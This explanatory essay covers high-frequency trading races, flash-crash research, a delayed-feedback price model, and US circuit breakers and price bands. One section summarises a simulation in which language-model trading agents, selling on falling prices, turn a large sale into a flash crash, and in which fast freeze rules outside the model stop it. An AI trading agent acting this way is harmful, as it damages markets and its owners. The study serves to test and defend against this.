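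Mosaic Finance, a Paris trading firm, claims that competitors broke Eurex's rules by sending millions of malformed messages, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*. Celent's *Déjà Queue* reports that Mosaic puts the advantage at 3.2 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel a meter, and says the technique has diverted €75 to €100 million a year since 2022. The technique allegedly needs three times the usual number of connections to the exchange, each costing €72,000 a year, so Eurex would earn more from firms that used it.

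Eurex denies that the practice exists, and a court blocked Mosaic's lawsuit on procedural grounds. But the exchange changed how it monitors connections from April 2026, and market participants told Global Trading that the change ends the technique (*Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*). The sums come from Mosaic, which has a grievance. Even so, Eurex's own explanation confirms that a few nanoseconds can decide who trades.

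Crypto markets have sped up too. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines a form of arbitrage that requires two trades in quick succession. On the exchange Binance, the most common delay between the two trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under ten, while the profit from each pair of trades declined. The steady profits that Budish and colleagues found are therefore not a general law, since competition can also shrink price gaps.

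On blockchains, which are shared public ledgers of transactions, traders race by sending many copies of the same order, and the copies clog the network. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) uses the public record of these copies to measure how much effort goes into racing. In most stock markets, only the exchange can see the failed attempts.

### Paying for the president's posts sooner

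Firms can also gain time by getting the news itself earlier. On 1 August 2026, President Trump's media company began selling Truth API, a direct feed of posts from Truth Social, where the president often announces policy. Access to the ten most popular accounts costs $60,000 to $100,000 a month (Axios, *Wall Street finds new edge behind Trump's presidential paywall*, 2026). Within two weeks the company said it had more than ten customers, most of them high-frequency trading firms (Fortune, 2026).

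Fortune and the company disagree about what these customers are buying. Fortune wrote that customers receive posts milliseconds before the public does. The company told Axios that the posts are already public when they reach the feed. If Fortune is right, subscribers have information that nobody else has, much as Fisk did. If the company is right, subscribers are paying for a head start in the race to snipe the quotes of traders who have not yet read the posts.

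The posts can move prices. Brent crude oil fell nearly 11% after Trump postponed strikes on Iran's energy infrastructure in a post on 23 March 2026. A few hours after the feed opened, he posted that he had canceled other strikes on Iran, and oil fell by nearly 5%. But oil markets were closed when that second post appeared, so everyone had time to read it before trading began, and a lead of a few milliseconds gave oil traders no advantage.

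Joe Saluzzi, co-founder of the brokerage Themis Trading, told Fortune (2026) before the launch that about 100 high-frequency firms might be willing to pay, and that for the big ones "it's going to be something they need". At the reported prices, 100 subscribers would pay $72 million to $120 million a year, roughly matching or exceeding Budish and colleagues' estimate for all E-mini and SPY arbitrage. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill to ban the sale. As long as the sale continues, firms that don't subscribe risk having their quotes sniped by those that do, and subscribers gain no advantage over one another.

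## Does faster adjustment make markets less stable?

Firms pay for speed because it helps them win races to trade, and each would pay even if the result were a more fragile market. Whether speed makes a market fragile depends partly on how soon traders can see the effects of their own and others' trades. A small model illustrates why, though it leaves out most of what happens in a real market.

### Correcting a price with old information

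Suppose a share is worth $40 and trades at $41. Let *x* be the gap between the price and the true value, here $1. Traders sell when the price looks too high and buy when it looks too low, and they push harder when the gap looks larger. But their information is τ seconds old, so at time *t* they respond to the gap as it was at *t* − τ:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* × *x*(*t* − τ)

The left side is how fast the gap is changing, and *k* is the adjustment speed. If *k* is 0.1 per second, traders who see a gap of $1 push the price back by ten cents a second. A higher *k* would close the gap sooner if there were no delay, but with a delay, traders keep correcting a gap they have already closed, and the price overshoots.

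The outcome depends on *k* multiplied by τ, which is the share of the original gap that traders trade away before they see any effect of their own trades. If *k*τ is at most 1/*e*, or about 0.37, the gap closes smoothly. If it is between 1/*e* and π/2, or about 1.57, the price swings around the true value before settling there. Above π/2, each swing is larger than the one before.

These limits come from trying a solution of the form *x* = *e*^(λ*t*), which works if λ = −*k* × *e*^(−λτ). The gap shrinks without swinging if λ is a real number, which is possible only if *k*τ is at most 1/*e*. When *k*τ is exactly π/2, the solution *x* = cos(*kt*) keeps swinging by the same amount forever, because the traders' response always arrives a quarter of a cycle late.

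The table shows what happens with a two-second delay if the gap has stood at $1 for a while before traders begin to respond. A minus sign means the price is below the true value.

| *k* (per second) | *k*τ | Gap after 2 seconds | Gap after 4 seconds | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | $0.80 | $0.62 | Shrinks smoothly to $0.29 after 10 seconds |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | $0.00 | −$0.50 | Swings back to $0.24 after about 9 seconds, then settles |
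| 1 | 2.0 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | Reaches −$1.50 after 3 seconds and $2.08 after about 7, then keeps growing |

The traders in the last row have the same goal as those in the first, and equally good information. They make matters worse because they correct the gap twice before they see that it has closed. If their information were only 0.2 seconds old, *k*τ would fall to 0.2, and they would close the gap as smoothly as the traders in the first row do, but in a tenth of the time.

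Faster trading is therefore safe in this model if feedback speeds up by the same factor. It becomes dangerous when it is too fast for the feedback, as it was on 6 May 2010, when algorithms traded within milliseconds and some trade reports arrived more than a minute late. People who supervise a market face the same limit. An official who needs a minute to see the effect of each step could remove at most about 0.6% of the gap per second without overshooting.

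The model assumes that everyone knows the true value and always trades toward it. A stop-loss order does the opposite, because it sells when the price has fallen. If most traders behaved like that, the minus sign in the equation would become a plus. The gap would then grow even if their information were up to date, and a higher *k* would make it grow faster. So to judge whether speed is dangerous in a real market, we need to know what makes traders buy and sell, as well as how fast they do it.

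### Price spikes too fast for people

In the first large search for instability at machine speed, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) found 18,520 mini flash crashes and upward spikes in US share prices from 2006 to 2011, about a dozen per trading day. Each was a move of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, in which the price moved at least ten times in one direction before it turned. These events usually affect one share at a time. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, they were so frequent that many people in the market stopped keeping track of them.

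Johnson and colleagues argued that markets behave differently when events are too fast for people to react to. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate, and in many everyday situations people need about a second to notice something and act on it. For crashes and spikes lasting more than a second, the number of small and large moves followed a regular pattern called a power law, which also describes price changes over hours and days. The pattern no longer held when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. About ten times as many crashes and spikes lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000.

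They attributed this to crowding. In their model, *N* traders watch the last *m* price moves, and each follows whichever of its trading rules has worked best lately. There are 2^(*m*+1) substantially different rules, or 16 if *m* is 3. Ten traders spread over 16 rules seldom act together. With 1,000 traders, about 60 share each rule, so they buy and sell together. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings four times as large in a crowded market like this, but only twice as large in an uncrowded one.

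The model does not include human reaction times. Johnson and colleagues connected it to trading speed by assuming that very fast algorithms must be simple and use little past information, which leaves them few rules to choose from. This assumption is plausible, but their price data did not show who was trading or why. They acknowledged that other explanations might fit and that deciding between them might require more detailed data.

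Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied 5,140 mini flash crashes from September to November 2008 and May 2010. They traced most of them to the US rule requiring orders to go to whichever exchange shows the better price. The rule protects only the best quote on each exchange. A trader can avoid waiting for an order to be routed elsewhere by sending an intermarket sweep order, which the exchange fills immediately. In return, the trader must send other orders at the same moment to take the best quotes on other exchanges.

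One such order can cause a mini flash crash. Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at $40.00 and for another 100 at every third cent below that, down to $39.67. Exchange B has buyers for 100 shares at $40.00 and for 5,000 at $39.99. Someone sends sweep orders to sell 1,200 shares on A and 100 on B. The seller has taken the best quotes on both exchanges, and so has obeyed the rule. The price on A has dropped by just over 0.8% in 11 steps without any algorithm reacting to another, while buyers for 5,000 shares at $39.99 are still waiting on B.

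Goldman Sachs shares fell in this way on 7 October 2008. The price dropped $1.89, or 1.6%, in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately returned to its earlier level. The last 57 of the 58 trades in the fall carried the sweep-order label. Golub and colleagues attributed about 68% of the events in their sample to sweep orders. Another 5% began when an exchange forwarded part of an order to satisfy the best quotes elsewhere and then filled the rest from its own thin book. They could not classify the remaining 27%.

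Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a faulty rule was responsible, because spikes were about as common as crashes. That is a good argument against blaming a rule that restricts only selling, but not against blaming sweep orders, because buyers can sweep the order book as easily as sellers can.

The timing of the events also suggests that speed was not the main cause. Golub and colleagues counted 2,919 of them in October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, and 672 in November, and trading technology cannot have changed that much in a month.

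But their results do not rule out that fast traders were responsible, because a label shows how an order traded, not who sent it or why. Golub and colleagues suspected HFTs because ordinary investors could not send sweep orders themselves, but they presented this as speculation. They also found that in 38% of the events, the best displayed quote disappeared before anyone could trade with it. Trading conditions stayed worse afterward. The average bid-ask spread, based on the best quotes across all exchanges, rose from 0.24% of the share price in the minute before an event to 0.58% in the minute after.

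Newer data suggest that thin order books contribute to these events. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and another 100, most of them the same, in 2021. It found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 492 of the 2021 events came on 28 January, when investors rushing to buy back borrowed shares disrupted trading. Events were most common just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. and just after it closed at 4:00 p.m., when traders cancel many of their waiting orders.

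In 40 to 62% of these events, depending on the year and direction, the best quote jumped by more than 0.5% at once, whereas we would expect a chain of fast reactions to move the price in many small steps. The largest jumps tended to come after little trading, and the bid-ask spread had usually begun to widen before the event started. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that canceled orders probably leave a gap in the order book, and an ordinary market order then moves the price across it. The pattern was similar in 2007–08, 2014 and 2021, even though HFTs' share of trading changed a lot over those years.

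The three physicists had records of trades and best quotes but not of the full order book, so they had to infer the role of cancellations. Fast traders can also cancel orders quickly, and many firms reacting to the same signal may create a gap in the book. The evidence weakens the idea that most spikes come from algorithms trading against each other in a loop, but it doesn't establish how much speed contributes to the gaps.

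Henrichs and colleagues measured recovery as the share of the move that later trades reversed. A few prices recovered after one trade, but most, unlike Goldman's, at first stayed near the extreme they had reached. It was usually clear within 50 to 100 trades whether a price would recover almost fully or only partly.

Studies that identify the traders find that HFTs add to these events more than they start them. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025) wrote *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, which introduces a new way to pick out the fastest and most extreme moves. Using it, they again found that HFTs make such moves worse, but saw no evidence that HFTs trigger them. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examined mini flash crashes in 350 large UK shares from January 2014 to June 2015. On average, the firms that seemed to drive the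 moves were mainly brokers trading for customers, though some used technology much like that of HFTs.

### Ordinary trading days

Most trading takes place when markets aren't crashing, and in those conditions the evidence for automation is strong. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began sending out updated quotes automatically, which let algorithms see the current state of the market sooner and so shortened τ in the delay model. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used this change in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) to estimate how algorithms affect a market. The change gave algorithms an advantage for a reason unrelated to which shares they chose to trade. Simply comparing shares with more and less algorithmic trading would be misleading, because algorithms may choose shares that are already easy to trade.

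The three economists measured algorithmic trading by the flow of electronic messages to the exchange. According to Golub and colleagues' summary of the results, algorithms narrowed bid-ask spreads and made quotes more informative, especially for large companies. Algorithms also reduced market makers' losses to better-informed traders, probably because market makers could update old quotes sooner.

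Other early studies mostly agreed. Hendershott and Ryan Riordan found that algorithms trading the 30 largest German shares tended to offer liquidity when spreads were wide and use it when they were narrow, which should steady prices. They found no sign that algorithms increased volatility. Jonathan Brogaard studied 120 US shares and found that HFTs reduced volatility and often posted the best price. But HFTs supplied only about a quarter as much depth as other traders, which matters for large orders.

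According to later work, prices can respond faster to information and still contain less of it. In *Asymmetric speed bumps*, Baldauf and Mollner cite research by Brian Weller (2018) suggesting that faster trading reduces the amount of information that reaches the market. Suppose an investor spends a month studying a company and concludes that its shares are too cheap. The investor recovers the cost of the research by buying before the price rises. If fast traders detect the first few purchases and raise their prices, the investor earns less from the research, and fewer people will do such research. Baldauf and Mollner therefore describe a trade-off between narrower spreads and more informative prices.

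The 2003 change replaced a slow process with an automatic one, so we can't learn much from it about the race over microseconds. The Oxford Martin School's *Are ultra-fast markets harmful?* likewise finds the case for tiny gains in speed less clear than the case for electronic trading.

Another weakness of averages, which Golub and colleagues stress, is that rare failures barely affect them. If a mini flash crash raises a share's spread from 0.24% to 0.58% for one minute, the average for the day rises by less than 0.001 percentage points. A study of average spreads could therefore find that markets had improved and miss the crash. Bellia and colleagues concluded that HFTs improve liquidity in normal times but use it up in flash crashes. More liquidity on a normal day is a benefit, but it is not evidence that the liquidity will last through a large sale.

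### People and robots in the laboratory

An experiment can change the speed of trading while keeping everything else the same, which no one can do on a real exchange. In *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, Cartlidge and Cliff tested the claims of Johnson and colleagues by putting students and software robots in the same artificial market on 21 March 2012. Each market ran for ten minutes and had six students and six robots, with three buyers and three sellers in each group. Each student was matched with a robot that received the same instructions, such as to buy eight units at no more than a certain price each. Students earned £25, and the two with the highest profits won an iPad.

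The robots all used the same trading strategy, but Cartlidge and Cliff set them to wait 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds between actions, so that some were much faster than the students and others much slower. If everyone had traded at random, about half of all trades would have been between two students or two robots.

| Robots' sleep cycle | Trades between two people or two robots |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 58.5% |
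| 1 second | 54.2% |
| 5 seconds | 53.5% |
| 10 seconds | 47.5% |

Only the result for the fastest robots was clearly different from half. People and machines had begun to trade in partly separate groups, as Johnson and colleagues expected, but Cartlidge and Cliff saw a gradual change rather than a sudden shift at human reaction speed. They called their evidence tentative.

The robots' speed made no visible difference to how close trades came to the price at which supply matched demand. Trades began about 10% away from that price and ended about 1% away, whichever robots took part. This is some evidence against the view that fast machines destabilize any market they enter. But the experiment could not have produced a crash, because each participant could only buy or only sell, and had a fixed limit on the price. It therefore left out the behaviors that mattered most in 2010, which were market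 makers leaving and traders reselling what they had just bought.

The speeds also differed less than they appear to in the table. Robots woke early whenever a new order or trade arrived, so a robot with a ten-second cycle could sometimes respond much sooner. And the comparison rests on only 23 usable markets, after one student's screen failed.

An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Too Fast Too Furious* by Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, reported that faster trading agents can make markets less efficient. While analyzing the 2012 experiments, Cartlidge and Cliff found that a bug in the robots' software had affected the earlier paper's results. With the bug fixed, robots of every speed earned slightly more than people did, and the fastest seemed to do best, although the differences between robot speeds were too small to be sure about. The earlier paper is therefore poor evidence that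 speed causes harm.

Speed can still hurt the trader who uses it. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) ran markets with people and simple trading robots. The robots outperformed people when the numbers of buyers and sellers matched. In unbalanced markets, including some with only one or two participants on one side, the fast robots did worse than both people and slow robots. Peng and colleagues call this a speed trap. One likely reason is that a seller with no competitors can hold out for a better price, and a program built to trade quickly gives up that advantage. The result is about profits, so it doesn't show that prices became less stable.

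### Language-model traders in a simulated market

Some investors now let large language models, the software behind chatbots, buy and sell shares for them. These agents are slow by market standards, but their decisions may be much more alike than those of older automated traders. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested what could happen when hundreds of these agents own the same share. Some of their tests involve an attacker who plants false news, but in the tests described here there is no attacker and nobody has tampered with the agents.

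Wang and Saxena first measured how OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash trade. They showed each model 108 market snapshots, three times each. A snapshot gave recent prices and described a holding of 300 shares, either just bought or already worth 3% less than its purchase price. The model then chose to buy, sell or hold. Without any news, the OpenAI model never traded. The DeepSeek model often sold when the price had fallen and the holding was losing money, and it did so in 89% of cases after a fall of 6% in five minutes. The Google model tended to buy after a fall if the holding had just been bought, but sometimes sold if the holding was already losing money.

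The two computer scientists then built a simulated market in one share, worth a constant $100, that runs for an hour in steps of one second. Each second, the price changes by

price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount

The price impact starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise to five times that when prices become volatile, because real order books also thin out then. Value traders keep the price near $100 by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it is below $100 and selling at the same rate when it is above.

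In calm conditions, then, value traders close about 3.2% of any gap each second, which is the *k* of the delay model. They respond to almost current prices, so on their own they bring the price back smoothly. If a large investor sells 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price falls until the gap reaches $2.50, where value traders are also buying 200 a second. In Wang and Saxena's runs, the price fell by 2.6% on average, and the market absorbed the sale.

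Language-model agents can turn that sale into a crash. Each agent in the simulation owns 300 shares and takes 240 seconds to make a decision, a delay that Wang and Saxena measured in a popular open-source trading agent. Its chance of selling is based on the model's answers to the snapshots, and when it sells, it sells all its shares in one order. The same sale caused a flash crash, which Wang and Saxena define as a fall of at least 5%, in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% of runs with 300. With 800, the price fell by at least 10% in 98% of runs.

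The 300 agents owned only 90,000 shares between them, fewer than the market had absorbed from the large investor. But if they all sold within one four-minute cycle, they would add 375 shares a second to the investor's 200. Not all of them sold, but those that did pushed the price lower, which made the next agents more likely to sell. Google agents had a similar effect only in much larger numbers: the market crashed in 58% of runs with 600 of them and 92% with 800. OpenAI agents had no effect, because they did not respond to price changes. All three kinds were equally fast, so the difference came from their reasons for selling.

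Decision delay both causes and limits harm. In a separate test, the investor sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without the agents, this sale lowered the price by 9.2%. In one run with them, their orders arrived when the sale was nearly over. The price would soon have begun to recover, but the agents pushed it down from about $91 to $82. They were responding to a fall that was about to end, like the traders in the delay model who correct a gap that has already closed.

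Faster agents made the crash much worse, however. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Time between decisions | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 240 seconds | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 13.6% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 24.2% | 35.9% |

The DeepSeek agents sell because the price is falling, which changes the minus sign in the delay equation to a plus. Greater speed therefore lets more of them sell before the value traders have absorbed the earlier orders. Fresher information would have helped the agents if they had been trying to bring the price back to $100.

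### A fast path and hard limits

Wang and Saxena stopped these crashes with two rules that work outside the language model. One is a fast path, a simple program that can freeze an agent's new orders for ten minutes without waiting four minutes for the model's response. It acts when the price falls within a minute by more than three times the standard deviation, or typical size, of one-minute moves in a calm market. Given the random noise in the simulation, this is a fall of very roughly 0.2%.

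The other rule sets hard limits. No agent may own more than 300 shares, and an agent that has lost 3% on a full holding must stop trading. With 400 agents and both rules, the average fall was 2.6% after the smaller sale and 9.2% after the larger one, the same as with no agents. The fast path alone gave the same result. Under the hard limits alone, the fall after the smaller sale was slightly deeper, at 3.3% with DeepSeek agents.

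The results depended on a rule that agents stopped trading and kept their shares when they reached their loss limit. When Wang and Saxena replaced this rule with a stop-loss order at the same 3% limit, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, some of which included false news. Each forced sale pushed other agents past their own limits. The fast path did not prevent this after the larger sale, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

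A freeze could trap investors in a share that has lost value. To test this, Wang and Saxena ran the simulation with a lasting 8% drop in the share's true value. Without the rules, 400 agents drove the price about 10% below the share's new value, and the agents' owners ended up worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the rules, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. The rules also caused false alarms. In an hour with no shock, the fast path froze 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Google agents 2.4 times.

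The recovery is partly built into the simulation, because its value traders always know that the share is worth $100 and never run out of money. A fixed true value also steadied Novotny's order-book model, where a sudden large sale caused 89 breaches of borrowing limits while it lasted and none afterward. Wang and Saxena's market also has no market makers who might withdraw. Higher price impact in volatile periods represents their withdrawal, but it cannot show how a particular firm would respond to the agents or to the freeze.

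The crashes are this large partly because the simulated market is thin. A sale worth about $12 million moves the price by 2.6%, which would be unusual for a large company's stock. With twice as many value traders, the smaller sale made the price fall by an average of only 2.2%, even with 400 DeepSeek agents. When price impact did not rise with volatility, the average fall was 4.3%, just short of a flash crash. A mixture of the three models produced a fall of 4.9%.

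Real agents would not all take 240 seconds to decide either. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, the sales were more spread out, and the average fall after the larger sale was 13.3% instead of 17.3%. The exact crash rates are also less certain than they look, because each model gave only nine answers for each market situation. Redrawing those answers at random put the share of runs that crashed anywhere from 40 to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents, and from 0 to 100% with 800 Google agents.

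According to Wang and Saxena, the brokerage Robinhood had already reported more than 150,000 accounts with such trading agents by September 2026. That total does not show how many of the accounts hold the same thinly traded share and would sell it for the same reason within a few minutes.

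## Circuit breakers, trade cancellations and limits on firms

The fast path in Wang and Saxena's simulation froze the language-model agents and left everyone else free to trade. Real exchanges mostly rely on a less selective safeguard called a circuit breaker, which pauses or limits trading for everybody when prices move too far or too fast. The US adopted its rules in response to two crashes. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, and the next year exchanges adopted a market-wide halt (IEX, *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*). After the crash of 6 May 2010, exchanges added limits for single shares and rewrote the rules for canceling trades, and the SEC required brokers to check orders before sending them.

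### What a pause can do

In the imaginary order book at the start, a sale of 1,400 shares used up the buy orders near $40, and a stop-loss order then sold 200 shares at a cent each. Many investors might have paid $39, but they needed more than a few milliseconds to notice the chance. If the exchange stops trading after the first sale, those investors can post orders and the owner of the stop-loss order can cancel it. The exchange can then reopen with an auction, as CME did in 2010.

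A pause also gives traders time to see the results of their last trades before they make any more. If traders in the delay model see prices two seconds late, a pause of more than two seconds is enough. People need longer than that. A common argument for the halts adopted after 1987 is that brokers can use the time to reach clients, get new instructions and collect extra money from those who have borrowed to invest, according to *Critical Market Crashes*, which also lists the objections. Five seconds were enough for algorithms to put orders back in the E-mini's book in 2010, but no pension fund manager can read the news, call a broker and place an order in that time.

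A pause doesn't make a share worth more, so if bad news caused the fall, the price will probably fall again when trading resumes. A pause doesn't oblige anyone to buy either, and a market maker who left for fear of better-informed sellers may be just as afraid five minutes later. During the pause, an investor who has to repay a loan that afternoon cannot sell shares to raise the cash. France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest cumulative losses. The breakers did not prevent the fall, but these countries differed from others in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that the breakers did harm.

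### Price bands for single shares

The first fix came within weeks of the 2010 crash. That June, the SEC approved rules that paused trading in a share if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp*. The pause began only after a trade at the bad price, so one mistaken trade could halt a share that was otherwise trading normally. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks such trades in advance. It began as a pilot and became permanent in April 2019.

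The LULD Plan sets a price band around each share's average price over the past five minutes, called the reference price. For companies in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, two indexes of large US companies, the limits are 5% above and below the reference price if the share costs more than $3. If the reference price of such a share is $25.00, no US exchange may trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. Most smaller companies have limits of 10%, and very cheap shares have wider ones. For large companies, the percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

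Suppose heavy selling brings the best sell price down to $23.75, the lowest the rule allows, and nobody buys at that price. The share enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75, or the sellers cancel their offers, trading carries on. Otherwise the share's home exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend.

The band moves with the price. If the five-minute average drops to $24.00, the lower limit drops to $22.80. A share that fell by a steady 1% a minute would stay inside its band and lose about 45% of its value in an hour. The rule therefore limits how fast a price can fall, but not how far, which makes it suited to flash crashes. With a reference price of $40, a 5% band would have blocked every Accenture trade below $38.

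In 2025, US shares and funds entered limit states 97,195 times, and 10,763 of these led to trading pauses, about 43 a day, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Pauses rose by more than a fifth from 2024. The thousand or so large companies in the top tier together averaged fewer than one pause every two days. About 65% of pauses were in smaller companies whose shares cost at least $3.

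The committee saw no need to adjust the bands, but it represents the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, FINRA, so it was judging its own system. A count of pauses also cannot show how many prices would have recovered without one. The limit states are more informative. Almost nine in ten ended within 15 seconds without a pause, so usually either a buyer appeared or the sellers changed their minds.

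The bands also back up a ban on stub quotes, the offers to buy at a cent that produced the penny trades of 2010. That November the SEC approved rules requiring market makers to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best price, 8% for large companies during most of the day. Both protections remain in place in 2026. A buy order below the lower band can still remain in the order book, but the public data feed marks it as unexecutable. The ban adds little liquidity, since a market maker can comply with a small buy order almost 8% below the best price.

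Until now the bands have covered only the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and other exchanges were due to begin trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up just 0.8% of volume in the second quarter of 2026. The SEC approved wider, fixed bands for these thinly traded hours in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The lower limit is generally 20% below the closing price or the 7:45 p.m. price, whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. If a share closes at $40 and trades at $42 at 7:45 p.m., it can trade between $32.00 and $50.40 that night.

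When a share reaches its overnight limit, trading does not pause automatically, but staff at the share's home exchange can halt it. The halt then lasts for the rest of the night, because more buyers are likely to be around the next day. This gives staff more discretion than the daytime rule does, when few others are watching the market.

### Canceling trades

Before the bands existed, exchanges dealt with absurd prices by canceling trades afterward. On the evening of 6 May 2010, they decided to cancel trades at least 60% away from earlier prices, a threshold nobody had known while trading. In September 2010, the SEC approved fixed thresholds for "clearly erroneous" trades. When only a few stocks were affected, a trade qualified if it was at least 10% away from the reference price for stocks priced up to $25, 5% for those between $25 and $50, and 3% for those above $50. When more than 20 stocks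 were affected at once, the threshold was generally 30%.

A fixed threshold for canceling trades makes it less risky to buy in a crash. The firm in the earlier example lost $15 on a share because exchanges canceled its purchase but not its resale. With a 5% threshold on a $40 share, exchanges would cancel trades at $38 or below. If the firm bought at $37.90 and resold at $38.50, it could still have only the purchase canceled, but it would lose just $1.50 by replacing the share at $40. It would also know when it made a trade whether that trade could be canceled.

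Canceling trades is the slowest form of human correction, and it can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Exchanges rely on it less now that the bands block most absurd prices. Since 2022, their rules have largely limited reviews to trades that the bands do not cover. Reviews continue overnight, however, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading to 23 Hours* and PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Launches Overnight Trading Hours*.

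### Halting the whole market

The market-wide circuit breaker stops trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. A 7% fall before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall before that time stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The SEC made these rules permanent in March 2022 with its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). Certain firms must take part in an annual test, and NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced one for 11 April 2026.

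An older version of the market-wide circuit breaker was in force on 6 May 2010. Its first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow. The index fell by about 9% at most that day, so trading continued. The S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its worst, and today's rule would have halted trading for 15 minutes. It is hard to say whether that would have helped. A halt would have prevented many of the trades at absurd prices in individual stocks, but it would also have shut out the buyers who brought the E-mini back within minutes.

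A market-wide circuit breaker stops stock, options and futures exchanges together, according to Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*. If only the stock exchanges stopped, people who wanted to sell shares would sell index futures instead. Arbitrageurs could not buy those futures and sell shares against them, so the futures market would have to absorb the selling alone. Something similar happened between stock exchanges in 2010, when only the NYSE slowed trading in some shares. The sterling crash of 2016 also showed that pausing one market can leave others without a price to follow.

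Coordination still has gaps. The trading firm Optiver, in *Market-wide circuit breakers*, warns that the joint rules do not apply before the stock market opens, when futures and share prices can diverge. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that even during the day, exchanges reopened at significantly different times after the halts of March 2020.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

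Pauses in single shares can also disrupt trading elsewhere. On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a slump in China, and Limit Up-Limit Down had its first severe test. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds. Some funds briefly traded more than 30% below their previous close, although the ordinary US shares they held had fallen much less.

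Arbitrageurs normally close such gaps. But suppose a fund's holdings are worth about $50 per fund share, and a fifth of them have not opened or are in a pause. An arbitrageur who buys the fund cannot sell that fifth and has only old prices for it. If those holdings could be worth 10% less than their old prices, the fund could be worth $1 less, so the arbitrageur will bid lower or not bid at all. With few buyers left, further selling pushes the fund's price to the limit of its own price band, and trading in it pauses too.

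Each pause might have made sense on its own, but together they interrupted the arbitrage that would have shown the funds were underpriced. Exchanges later agreed that no venue would resume trading in a paused security until its home exchange had reopened it, so that buyers and sellers would gather in one auction.

Evidence from London suggests that isolated halts can have the opposite effect. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that a suspension may not improve trading in the suspended share but can stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares when the market is falling. The number of halts probably explains the difference, because an arbitrageur can work around one missing price in a fund of a hundred shares but not twenty.

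### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Traders can see the market approaching a fixed threshold and may act before it gets there. Many suspect a magnet effect, in which the approach of a halt speeds up the selling that triggers it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains this effect with a model that compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker.

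The effect comes from the fear of being unable to sell. While the market is open, an investor who owns $100 of shares and owes $70 can sell some shares as the price falls and keep the debt covered. But if trading stops when the shares are worth $80 and restarts when they are worth $65, selling them will no longer raise enough to repay the loan, so selling before the halt is safer. Other investors reason the same way. Whoever buys from them will have to hold the shares through the halt, so the price must drop far enough to make that worthwhile, which brings it closer to the threshold. In the model, a circuit breaker generally lowers prices and makes them more volatile as they near the threshold.

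The four economists tested this on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. They measured the market's distance from the nearest threshold, as Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As that distance shrank, trading grew heavier, returns became more skewed toward falls, and volatility rose at an accelerating rate. Actual halts are so rare that it helps to be able to use days when the market came near a halt but didn't reach it, as this method does.

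But bad news can produce much of the same pattern. A market that is already down 5% is usually volatile, whether or not a halt lies ahead. The acceleration close to the threshold is harder to explain by bad news alone. Even so, the S&P 500 seldom fell that far between 2013 and 2020 except in March 2020, so the most relevant observations must come from only a few days.

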